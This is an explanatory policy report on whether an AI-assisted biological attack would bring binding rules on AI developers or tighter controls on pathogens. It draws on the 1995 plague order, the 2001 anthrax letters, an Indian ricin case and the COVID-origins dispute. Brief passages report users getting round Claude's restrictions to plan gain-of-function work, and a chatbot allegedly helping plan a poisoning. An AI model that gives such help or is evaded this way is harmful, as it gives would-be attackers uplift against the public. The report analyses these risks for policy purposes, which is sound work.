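# Would an AI-assisted biological attack lead to rules on AI developers?

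## The question and the two kinds of rule

A biological attack is the deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to hurt people, animals or crops. Terrorist groups have wanted the means for decades and have mostly failed to get them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, have given people a new reason to worry, because anyone can now ask them technical questions and get answers in plain language. In October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that among the misuses of AI he gave the most weight to its potential to change the stakes on bioweapons. He called this potential "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*.

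If someone used a chatbot to plan a biological attack and the police fully or partly stopped it, governments might respond with two kinds of rule. They could place binding duties on the companies that build the models, or they could tighten the rules on dangerous germs, synthetic DNA and laboratories, as the US Congress did after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and newsrooms in 2001. They could also do both, or prosecute the culprit and leave the rules unchanged.

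The answer is not obvious because an attacker needs knowledge, materials and skill, and a government can act on any of the three. The knowledge is which agent to use and how to get or make it. The materials are the agent itself or the ingredients and equipment for it. The skill is the practical competence that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. A law on AI companies affects access to the knowledge. Licences, inspections and checks on customers affect access to the materials, and limits on who may do which experiments affect, rather loosely, who gains the skill.

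Lawmakers would have reasons to regulate either AI developers or biological materials. A chat transcript with a well-known company's AI would be vivid evidence for regulating developers, and a senator could read it aloud. But health and agriculture departments already have lists of dangerous agents and inspectors to enforce them, and adding to a list is easier than setting up a new kind of regulator. Lawmakers could also argue that controls on materials would work better, since no one can make a pathogen from text alone.

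### Developer rules and material controls

Developer rules are binding duties on companies that build AI models, such as testing, audits, incident reports or limits on release. A company's voluntary promise to test its models is not a developer rule, because the company can drop it. One example of a developer rule would be a duty to tell the authorities when a user asks for help planning a weapon. No US law imposed this duty in July 2026, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation of ChatGPT users who had asked for such help.

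Material controls are rules on the physical means of a biological attack: dangerous agents, synthetic DNA, equipment and laboratories. Synthetic DNA is genetic material that a firm builds to order from a sequence the customer sends. The US government imposed new rules on ordering it in 2026. The journal *Science* covered the rules, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a digest of security news, listed them that November. Rules on research are also material controls because they apply to laboratories. A new federal policy, described in a July edition of *Our Picks*, has institutions and agencies weigh the possible consequences of risky experiments before the experiments receive public money.

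A rule's category depends on who must comply with it. A rule that makes DNA suppliers check their customers more closely is a material control, even if a minister justifies it entirely by citing chatbots. The distinction matters because a government can act on AI and bioweapons without requiring anything of AI companies.

A trigger is an event that causes a proposed rule to be adopted or a new one to be created. A rule that follows an attack was not necessarily triggered by it. If a bill already had the votes to pass before the attack, the attack did not trigger it, however often the sponsors named the victims in the debate. Better evidence of a trigger would be a stalled bill that starts to move within weeks of the attack, legislators who change sides and give the attack as their reason, or a new clause that addresses what the attacker did.

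A near-miss is an attempted or prepared attack that fails, or that the authorities stop, before it does serious harm. Ministers can cite the same foiled plot as proof that the danger is real or that the police already have what they need.

### What a model could add

A language model can explain scientific literature to someone who cannot follow it, gather scattered facts, answer follow-up questions and suggest why an attempt went wrong. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* describes the effect as reduced friction, meaning that planning and troubleshooting become easier, faster and cheaper. The user would still need a laboratory and a sample.

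There is some disagreement about who gains most from AI. McCallum worried about a "capability uplift" for people of comparatively low sophistication. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, puts more weight on those who already know a good deal. She told the Guardian that when AI helps trained researchers it amplifies expertise they already have, according to Digi24's Romanian report, *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Models can also be wrong. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, found that chatbots often gave bad advice to the beginners in a 2025 laboratory trial.

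Uplift is the word for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available sources such as the internet. It is a comparison, so a model that gives a correct and alarming answer may still give no uplift, if the same person would have found the answer with a search engine that afternoon. Some made-up numbers help. Take the chance that an attack succeeds as the product of three chances, one each for knowledge, materials and skill (which treats them as independent, a simplification):

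P(success) = P(knowledge) × P(materials) × P(skill)

Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of working out what to do from books and websites, and a 1 in 100 chance of having both the materials and the skill to do it. His overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.01, or 5 in 1,000. If a chatbot raises the first figure to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged, his overall chance rises to 9 in 1,000. This increase can be correctly described as 80 per cent or as 4 in 1,000. A campaigner for developer rules will quote the percentage, while a company will quote the absolute increase and add that the remaining obstacles are all physical.

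The formula also shows why a chat log is weaker evidence of uplift than it seems. The log proves that someone used a model, but showing uplift also requires knowing what they would have managed without it, which nobody can observe.

A model may also change what the authorities can see. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) points out that intelligence services have traditionally watched for odd purchases, movements of trained people and suspicious laboratory work, but a plotter can now do his early study in a private conversation with a model. If he runs an open model on his own computer, the company that built it never receives the conversation and so cannot report it. A limit on releasing such models would cover this case, but a reporting duty would not.

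### Whether it has happened

News reports and official statements up to November 2026 contain no biological attack with a confirmed chatbot role, and no conviction in such a case. A sealed court file could hold something the press has not found, but McCallum, who would probably know, said in October that the risk was "not yet manifest". There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, as Homeland Security News Wire noted the same month.

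One prosecution comes close. On 7 November 2025 the Anti-Terrorism Squad in Gujarat, western India, acting on confidential information, stopped a car at a toll plaza and arrested the driver, a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad. The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe* reports that police found three pistols, 30 cartridges and four litres of castor oil, and arrested two younger men soon afterwards. Police allege that the doctor was working for a handler in Islamic State's Central Asian branch and was trying to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans. A senior official cited his "AI searches", along with raw materials and equipment from his home, as signs of his intent. Investigators do not believe he had isolated the toxin or found a way to deliver it, although forensic reports allegedly detected traces of ricin. His lawyer says he had no ricin and that a stranger lured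 him into what he thought was a castor-oil business.

The evidence that AI played a part in this case is thin. Alexe relies on Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a private assessment which reports that the doctor used ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot to look into chemicals and suppliers. Indago tells readers to verify critical details independently. India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and filed charges in May. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reproduces long passages of the agency's statement, which describe handlers, weapons and a clandestine home laboratory but do not mention a chatbot. In August a court in Ahmedabad refused the doctor bail. According to Chavda's (2026) *અમદાવાદ*, a court story in the daily Gujarat Samachar, its reasons were that a professional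 doctor must have known how serious ricin is, that he had built a laboratory at home and that he had travelled with an illegal pistol.

Indian prosecutors have a biological case that, according to Indian police, involved AI searches. It is unclear whether the answers helped the plotter, as Digi24 notes, and the history of such plots gives some reason to doubt that they did. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, and nearly all of them came before chatbots existed. UN monitors say that instructions for toxic agents already circulate widely in extremist communities online, according to The Tribune's *India's ricin plot bust exposes ISIS push towards bioterrorism*. The plotter could have looked for instructions there in 2025, and he still seems to have got stuck.

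Two other episodes from 2026 are less like an AI-assisted biological attack. In September, Anthropic disclosed that researchers outside the United States had used Claude to plan gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties, on bird flu and other agents, according to Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026). Some had got round Claude's restrictions. However, legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, and nobody has alleged an attack. In November, a man sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* (2026) says he became suspicious after finding a note of substances and doses. If a court accepted his allegation, the ruling would help establish what a company owes to victims but would have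 little bearing on terrorism.

### Three invented cases

With no confirmed case to examine, it helps to have some imaginary ones that differ in the ways likely to matter to a legislature.

In Scenario A, the police foil a toxin plot before anyone is harmed. The plotter has been working at home with ingredients that anyone may buy, and detectives find months of conversation with a chatbot on his laptop. Synthesis screening, the practice of checking DNA orders and the people who place them, would not have caught him because he ordered no DNA. Controls on materials are hard to write for something like the castor bean, which farmers grow in bulk. A rule requiring the chatbot's developer to report the conversations might have exposed him sooner. The Indian case is the nearest real match, though there the police had a tip-off and the evidence about AI is thin.

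In Scenario B, a firm that makes DNA to order recognizes a sequence from a dangerous pathogen, withholds the order and calls the police. The customer turns out to have used a chatbot to plan the purchase. Because a material control has publicly worked, the natural next step is to require every supplier to do what this one did. The chatbot may look like a side issue, but someone will ask what would have happened if the customer had picked a careless supplier.

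In Scenario C a small attack kills several people and the model's role is disputed. The suspect asked a chatbot about the agent. Prosecutors call its answers decisive, while the company replies that he had laboratory training and could have read the same things in a library. Grieving and angry people push for immediate action, but experts may need years to settle the question of uplift, if they ever do. Claims about AI's role will come before findings. After the bombing near Delhi's Red Fort, for instance, OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an AI-generated note that drew on a news article about what the accused had done, called the role of AI "pivotal".

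### Policy windows, and what to ask of real cases

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the best-known theory of how crises turn into rules. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that run more or less separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work on for years, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of government. Now and then the streams meet and a "policy window" opens. People who already have a proposal then present it as a solution to the current problem. Windows close quickly, so proposals that are already drafted have a great advantage.

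This theory suggests that the response to an AI-assisted attack would depend on which bills had already been drafted, as well as on the attack itself. If a developer bill is in committee with sponsors and agreed definitions, Scenario A might lead lawmakers to pass it. If the only finished text is about DNA suppliers, they may pass that instead, even though the attack involved no DNA. The theory is hard to disprove by looking at past laws, because an old draft can be found for almost any of them. Testing it requires crises in which a draft was ready and nothing passed, and laws that officials wrote from scratch in a few weeks.

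Six questions make the real cases comparable.

1. What happened? This includes what officials believed at the time, since they act on that even when it later proves false.
2. How many people were harmed? If near-misses have produced rules as often as massacres have, the death toll cannot be doing all the work.
3. What was ready beforehand: a bill, a voluntary code, an agency with the power to act, or nothing?
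4. Who came under the new rule? It may be the culprit's own kind, his suppliers, or a company whose product he used.
5. How fast did it come? The date of adoption and the date on which anyone had to obey can be years apart.
6. Would the rule have stopped the culprit? Legislators can pass a measure within weeks, with the victims' families in the gallery, that would not have touched the man who prompted it.

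## The 1995 plague order and the 2001 anthrax letters

The first US rules on who may obtain dangerous human pathogens followed an incident in which nobody fell ill. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes to laboratories. When staff told him that only an established laboratory could open an account, he sent false paperwork presenting his home as one.

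According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015), the supplier shipped the vials four days after Harris phoned in the order. In the meantime he had grown impatient and called to complain, and what he said about his planned experiments worried the staff. They called the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC spoke to Harris, learned that his laboratory was in his house, and alerted the state health department. The state alerted the local health department, which called the police. Officers with a search warrant found the vials, still unopened, in the glove compartment of his car.

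Harris inspected wells and tanks for a food-testing laboratory. The company fired him for using its equipment and certification to get the bacteria without permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Prosecutors could not charge him with possessing plague bacteria, because no federal law stopped a private person from owning them. Burnham (1999), then head of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, told Congress in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America* that Harris had broken no law even by keeping the vials in his glove compartment. Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. He claimed to be writing a training manual for the Aryan Nations. Nobody proved that he planned an attack, so the case is a near miss only in a loose sense.

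### Why the 1996 rules covered only transfers

After the arrest, the National Security Council, which advises the president, started a review of federal rules on dangerous pathogens. The reviewers found controls on microbes that threaten livestock and crops but no equivalent for microbes that threaten people. The health secretary then set up a committee to close the gap, with members from the FBI, the army's infectious disease institute, the Postal Service and about ten other bodies. Morse co-chaired the committee, and his history of the episode is fairly sympathetic.

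CDC officials presented the committee's plan at a Senate hearing on 6 March 1996 (Senate Committee on the Judiciary, *Interstate transportation of human pathogens*, 1997). On 24 April, less than a year after Harris placed his order, President Clinton signed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which included the plan as section 511.

Congress responded to the plague order as part of a broad terrorism law, Public Law 104–132 (1996). In April 1995, a month before the order, a truck bomb had killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City, and Congress was already working on a large terrorism bill. Most of the resulting law does not concern germs. One section, for example, orders a study of whether manufacturers could put tracers in explosives. In Kingdon's terms, the bombing opened a policy window, and officials who had spent months on the plague problem had text ready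 for the bill. It is hard to know how Congress would have responded to Harris's case without the bombing.

Section 511 required the health secretary to list biological agents that could pose a severe threat to public health, and to regulate their transfer. The CDC published a draft rule in June 1996, and the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members to comment. The final rule took effect on 15 April 1997, nearly two years after Harris's order, and listed 42 agents and toxins, which became known as select agents. Anyone who shipped or received one had to register with the CDC, train their staff and have suitable facilities. Morse told a trade newsletter, in *Clinical specimens exempt from CDC regs*, that the rule "specifically regulates the shipment of just those agents".

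A person who already had anthrax in a freezer and never sent it to anyone therefore had nothing to register. The rule's narrow scope fits how it came about. The Harris case involved a sale, and the Senate hearing was about transport. The CDC already regulated the shipment of disease agents between states, so it could add to an existing regulation. Congress had also told the health secretary to keep the agents available for research and teaching. A rule on possession would have covered many hospital and university freezers, and the CDC had few inspectors and little enforcement experience. This explanation is an inference from the sequence of events, and other considerations may have mattered too.

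The rule prompted by Harris's order barred suppliers from sending plague to customers the CDC had not registered, and his home would not have qualified. The penalty was light, though. Burnham told Congress that someone who did what Harris did would be committing a misdemeanour under the new regulations.

### Four years of warnings

Congress soon knew about the gaps in the transfer rule. A House subcommittee discussed them in May 1999, as recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999). Fred Upton, the subcommittee's chairman, pointed out that the rule did not cover anyone who had acquired an agent before April 1997, grown one from a natural source or got one informally from a colleague. About 120 facilities had registered, out of an officially estimated 200 to 300, and the CDC had inspected roughly a dozen. Tom Bliley, who chaired the full committee,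 said that felons and members of extremist groups could lawfully own anthrax, plague or Ebola virus without telling anyone.

Burnham gave the subcommittee several cases in which this had mattered. Canadian customs officers had stopped Thomas Lavy with guns, white supremacist literature, $98,000 in cash and a container of ricin, but possessing the ricin was not in itself a federal crime. In 1997 police arrested Thomas Leahy for shooting his stepson and found a makeshift laboratory in his basement. Prosecutors doubted that they could show he meant to use his ricin as a weapon, and he pleaded guilty only after they found evidence about a different poison. Four members of an anti-government group went to prison for a ricin plot against a US marshal, but only because the FBI had found proof of the plan. The number of cases that the FBI opened on weapons of mass destruction rose from 37 in 1996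 to 181 in 1998. Most of the 1998 cases were biological, and in many of them the culprit had only threatened to release anthrax.

The Clinton administration had a remedy ready. James Reynolds of the Justice Department told the subcommittee that a forthcoming crime bill would create five offences:

- possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose
- handling agents with conscious disregard for public safety
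- possessing a select agent without registering it
- possessing a select agent as a "restricted" person, such as someone with a criminal record
- perpetrating a hoax about biological agents.

Administration officials disagreed about who would enforce these rules. Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, said that the CDC "clearly does not want to do it". According to Stupak, the CDC had said so in its written testimony, but someone removed the objection the day before the hearing. Henry Waxman, another Democrat, argued that inspection duties would damage the agency's working relationship with the scientists it depended on. Others worried about how much laboratories would have to pay for security that Congress had designed for nuclear weapons sites.

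Several members warned against waiting. Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican, did not want Congress to have to react later with a "72-hour solution". Upton said that policy in this area had been a history of reacting to bad events. Although the FBI had described several near-misses and the Justice Department had prepared a list of offences, Congress passed none of the possession offences over the next two years.

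### The letters

The anthrax letters went out in two batches, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two letters postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, went to the news presenter Tom Brokaw and the New York Post. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least one other probably reached a tabloid publisher in Florida, where Robert Stevens, a photo editor, fell ill. Officials announced on 4 October that he had anthrax, and he died the next day.

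At least 22 people caught the disease, 11 by breathing in spores and 11 through the skin. Five died: Stevens, two workers at the Brentwood postal centre in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, who probably received contaminated mail. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution. Investigators found spores in 35 postal facilities and mailrooms and in seven of the 26 buildings they tested on Capitol Hill. The Brentwood centre stayed shut for more than two years, and another in New Jersey did not reopen until March 2005.

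Legislators were among the targets. Daschle was the Senate majority leader, and an aide opened his letter in a Senate office building on 15 October, while Congress was finishing its main bill responding to 11 September. Leahy chaired the Judiciary Committee, which handled much of the bill. His letter was not found until 16 November. All four recovered letters were dated 11 September and ended with the words "Allah is great", which encouraged readers to connect them with al-Qaeda. Investigators did not know whether the sender was a foreign state, a terrorist organisation or one person, and they took years to reach a conclusion.

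### From proposal to statute

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 22 days after the announcement about Stevens. Section 817 contained two of the offences that Reynolds had listed in 1999. The first made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose. Agents in their natural environment were exempt, so the offence did not cover a plague-infected rodent on someone's land.

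The other banned "restricted persons" from possessing, shipping or receiving select agents. Morse sets out eight categories, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and most nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. Much of the list resembles the one in federal gun law. Ed Bryant, a Tennessee Republican, had compared the two problems at the 1999 hearing.

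Section 817 made some possession a crime but left the government without a full record of who had the agents. During the investigation of the letters, the FBI had asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax, in particular the Ames strain used in the letters. The CDC could name only the laboratories that had sent or received it since April 1997.

The requirement to register possession came with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act. *Bioterrorism*, a Congressional Research Service report (Redhead, Vogt and Tiemann, 2002), covers the Act's passage up to January 2002. Senators Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy introduced a bill on 15 November 2001, then reintroduced it on 4 December with 74 cosponsors so that it could skip the committee stage. The House bill appeared on 11 December and passed the next day by 418 to 2. On 20 December the Senate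 put its own text into the House bill and passed it. Negotiators from the two chambers needed almost six more months to settle their differences, and Bush signed the Act on 12 June 2002.

Much of the result was old. The table shows where the main parts came from.

| Part of the law | Earlier form | When it became law |
|---|---|---|
| List of dangerous agents, rules on transfers | Committee plan, March 1996 | April 1996, carried over in June 2002 |
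| Crime of possession without a peaceful purpose | Clinton crime bill, May 1999 | October 2001 |
| Ban on possession by restricted persons | Clinton crime bill, May 1999 | October 2001 |
| Registration of anyone who holds a listed agent | Clinton crime bill, May 1999; House bill H.R. 3160, 2001 | June 2002 |
| Checks on laboratory workers | Clinton proposals, May 1999, in outline | June 2002 |
| Public health planning and grants | Public Health Threats and Emergencies Act, 2000 | 2000, expanded in June 2002 |
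| Protection of drinking water | House bill, December 2001 | June 2002 |

In 2001, the U.S. House had also passed a bill, *HR 3160*, that would have made unregistered possession a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The bill relied on the 1996 registration system.

The possession rules had stalled since 1999 but moved within weeks of the letters, which is good evidence that the letters triggered them. However, the letters came so soon after 11 September that their separate effect is hard to isolate. Redhead and colleagues list ten Senate bills on bioterrorism from the autumn of 2001, and John Edwards introduced the earliest on 3 October, the day before the public heard of any anthrax case. Many officials were already thinking about germ weapons, partly because of Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack. The hijackings alone might have produced some kind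 of preparedness law. The letters had the most influence on the requirement to register possession, because it filled the gap the FBI had found when it asked for a list of laboratories.

Controls on agents were a small part of what Congress was funding. The Senate bill would have authorised $3.25 billion for 2002, including $640 million for the national stockpile of medicines, $509 million for smallpox vaccine and about $1.46 billion for states, local health departments and hospitals. The House wanted $170 million for drinking water. Both bills gave the Food and Drug Administration more power over domestic and imported food. By January 2002, while the Act was still being negotiated, Congress had already appropriated more than $3 billion to the health department for preparedness. The response to the letters had shown that the public health system was weak, and funding for it was popular in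 every state.

### How the select agent regime works

Two departments, health and agriculture, run the system today. It works as follows.

1. **Listing.** Each department keeps a list of agents and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, and reviews it at least every two years. Officials can add an agent without a new law. They added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and the SARS virus in 2013.
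2. **Registration.** Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register. The health department's duty to run the register is in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, which also requires it to keep the agents available for legitimate research.
3. **Personal checks.** A registered laboratory may give access only to people who need it. It sends their names and fingerprints to the government, and the FBI carries out what the regulations call a security risk assessment. This is a search for anything that would make the person "restricted", and for reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. The health or agriculture department then grants or refuses access.
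4. **Security and inspection.** The laboratory must have plans for physical security, safety and emergencies. Federal inspectors visit, approve and track shipments, and investigate reports of theft, loss or release.
5. **Penalties.** Under *Title 18* of the US Code, a restricted person who has a select agent faces up to ten years in prison. Someone who transfers one to a person he has reason to think is unregistered faces up to five.

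By the end of 2012 the system covered more than 400 facilities and over 13,000 approved people, compared with the roughly 120 facilities that had registered in 1999. The CDC had not wanted to be a regulator, and its reluctance had helped to delay the 1999 proposals, but after the letters Congress made it one.

### Would the Act have stopped the attacker?

Investigators looked at more than 1,000 possible suspects. In 2002 it became widely known that these included Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher whom the FBI later cleared. By 2007 genetic tests had convinced the bureau that the spores descended from a single flask at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there, had created and maintained the flask's contents. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment. The FBI named him as the sole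 culprit later that year, but because he had died, no court tested the evidence.

The Department of Justice set out a long circumstantial case against Ivins. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why. The envelopes came from a batch on sale at post offices near his home. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years and feared that the programme was about to end, but it revived after the attacks.

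The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used during the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), however, concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask but did not prove the connection, and that the Justice Department had overstated their strength. The council did not examine the rest of the case, and did not say that Ivins was innocent. The department's response, dated 15 February 2011, is in its *Amerithrax Documents*.

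If the FBI was right, the 2002 Act would probably not have stopped Ivins. His institute held anthrax legitimately and would have registered, and he was a legitimate user with an obvious need for access. The personal checks look for convictions, court commitments and known links to terrorism, and a respected army scientist would very likely have passed them. Gene Green, a Texas Democrat, had said in 1999 that many people who handle these agents have no criminal record until they misuse them. Ivins's later career is close to a direct test, because he still had an office at the institute when investigators searched it in November 2007, more than four years after the new regulations replaced the 1997 rule in February 2003.

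If the FBI was wrong about Ivins, whether the Act would have hindered the attacker depends on who it was. Registration and tracked shipments might have made it harder for an outsider to obtain the strain through an informal exchange between laboratories. Another insider would have been in the same position as Ivins. The Act would have helped the police more than the potential victims, because the police would have had a fuller list of laboratories in the first week of the investigation.

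Rules to guard against insiders came after the FBI had announced its conclusion. In July 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, and a federal panel chose 13, including anthrax. Laboratories that hold these "Tier 1" agents must assess a person's suitability before granting access, keep assessing it afterwards, and brief staff every year on how to spot a threat from a colleague. Morse writes that the finding about the source of the spores played an important role in designing these changes. They took almost nine years, whereas Congress had made unjustified possession a crime in just over three weeks.

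### What the rules cost researchers

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how much the laws hindered research, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010). They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after 2002 and compared the counts with research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not on the select agent list.

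| Papers per $1 million of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 |

The study estimated that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. The Scientist reported the result under the headline *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, which was stronger than the study's finding. Output per dollar also fell by about a third for the unregulated bacterium used as the control, so something other than the rules contributed to the increase. As a crude correction, dividing the fall for each agent by the fall for the control gives a cost per paper about 3.7 times as high for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola.

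Even these figures may exaggerate the effect of the law. Morse objects that the study did not account for the kind of research being done or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding rose steeply after 2001, and a field often spends money less efficiently when it suddenly receives a lot of it. The total number of papers rose, more institutions took part and new scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. Morse worked for the CDC, which enforces the rules, so he had some reason to be sceptical of the study, but these objections are fair, and Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

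The rules also imposed burdens that are harder to measure. Some microbiologists say that curators destroyed their collections to avoid registering them, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of researchers working with select agents said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that the first prosecutions had frightened scientists, and described a young man whose criminal record threatened his hopes of a military career. Still, 93 per cent of investigators in a later survey thought the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the checks on individuals as the most effective part of the rules.

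The benefit is even harder to measure. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and the FBI confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, a package that a courier's machinery had destroyed. This record is reassuring, but laboratories had no general duty to report thefts before the regime, so there is no baseline for comparison. Registration also does little to stop someone with modest training from looking for the many select agents that occur in nature.

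### Countries that reacted differently

An attack in one country can change the law in another. *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* describes a flurry of new regulations abroad after the American anthrax letters. It lists France, Canada and Singapore among the countries with the strictest rules. French laboratories that break the rules face criminal sanctions.

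Germany had a run of anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but passed no new biosecurity law. It already had laws on the safe handling of pathogens, beginning with an act of 1900 under which scientists need certain qualifications and a state licence. German officials treated bioterrorism mainly as part of the wider problem of infectious disease. Because Germany already licensed its scientists, it had less to add than the United States, where an embarrassing gap in the law let anyone own plague bacteria until October 2001.

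### Suppliers of germs and suppliers of advice

These American rules all apply to people who hold, ship or want dangerous agents, not to people who publish information about how to use them. Burnham told Congress at the 1999 hearing that recipes and methods of dissemination were available in "how to" literature and over the Internet, but he asked for laws on possession, hoaxes and threats, not on publishing. The nearest federal provision, also from 1999, makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent federal crime to result or knows that the pupil is planning one. A website owner without that intent or knowledge has little to fear from it.

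The anthrax letters give little idea of whether Congress would also leave AI developers alone, because they revealed a gap in the control of germs rather than of advice. No single company's product had advised the attacker in 2001, so nobody could hold up a transcript or summon a chief executive to explain it. If Ivins was the attacker, he was one of the country's leading experts on anthrax and hardly needed advice.

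The culture collection that supplied Harris is a better comparison for an AI developer. It was a named supplier, its product was in the suspect's car, and its checks had failed to detect a fraudulent customer. Although no one had been injured, officials imposed binding duties on such suppliers and their customers within two years, with the cooperation of the scientists' main professional society. On this precedent, a developer whose chatbot had advised the plotter in Scenario A, the foiled toxin plot, should expect attention from lawmakers.

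The 1997 rule is a limited precedent for AI because it depended on a list of 42 agents and a few hundred laboratories, whereas a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users who can ask about anything. Regulating a chatbot's answers raises free speech questions that regulating vials of plague does not. The drafters of the 1996 law could also draw on existing controls on animal and plant diseases. The staff who became suspicious and called the CDC offer a more promising parallel. As far as the published accounts show, no law required them to call, and their call is why the police found the vials unopened. A duty on developers to report dangerous conversations would make this kind of voluntary report mandatory.

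The select agent regime could push lawmakers toward or away from rules on AI developers. It gives them a quick way to act on materials after another attack, but section 817 and the 2002 Act have already made some of the easy changes. In the United States, the plotter in Scenario A would already be committing a crime by possessing the toxin, punishable by up to ten years in prison. A senator who wanted to announce something new would have less left to propose on possession than in 2001, and might turn to the company whose AI had answered the plotter's questions.

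## The dispute over COVID-19's origins and rules on research

The select agent rules followed events in which someone had clearly ordered or mailed a dangerous germ. COVID-19 led to new rules on laboratories even though nobody has established that a laboratory was involved. The disease appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019 and killed more than 1.1 million people in the United States. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where it came from.

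### Two explanations

Many scientists believe that the virus jumped from animals to people in nature and came to light when it spread at a wildlife market in Wuhan, according to CityNews' *Anthony Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026). The rival explanation is an accident at a laboratory in the city, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. Researchers might have altered a virus that then escaped, or one of them might have caught an unaltered virus from a bat or a sample. In a 2023 summary reproduced by the conservative website Townhall, almost all US intelligence agencies judged that the virus was not genetically engineered, and all judged that it was not developed as a weapon.

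An advisory group of 27 experts studied COVID-19's origins for the World Health Organization for more than three years. In June 2025 it reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals (WHO, 2025). China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of the market animals or information about safety at Wuhan's laboratories, and the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration. In *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, 23 of the group's members wrote that they could not be certain without more data.

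US agencies disagree about the origins of COVID-19. *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes a January 2025 memo that the group obtained by suing the government. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that is sympathetic to the laboratory theory, quotes passages that officials had blacked out until November 2026 about how confident the agencies were.

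| Who | Most likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related incident (undecided in 2023) | Low |
| Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural contact with an animal | Low in 2021 |
| WHO advisory group | Spillover from animals | No formal level, "no certainty" |

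Two agencies had changed their confidence because of new reporting, but the government has not said which ones. Hart notes that every agency known to have changed its mind has moved towards a laboratory origin. The CIA's move is weaker evidence than it sounds because it did not rest on new intelligence. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the Biden administration had asked for the review, and Trump's new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, released the result two days after taking office. Low confidence meant the evidence was thin, inconclusive or contradictory.

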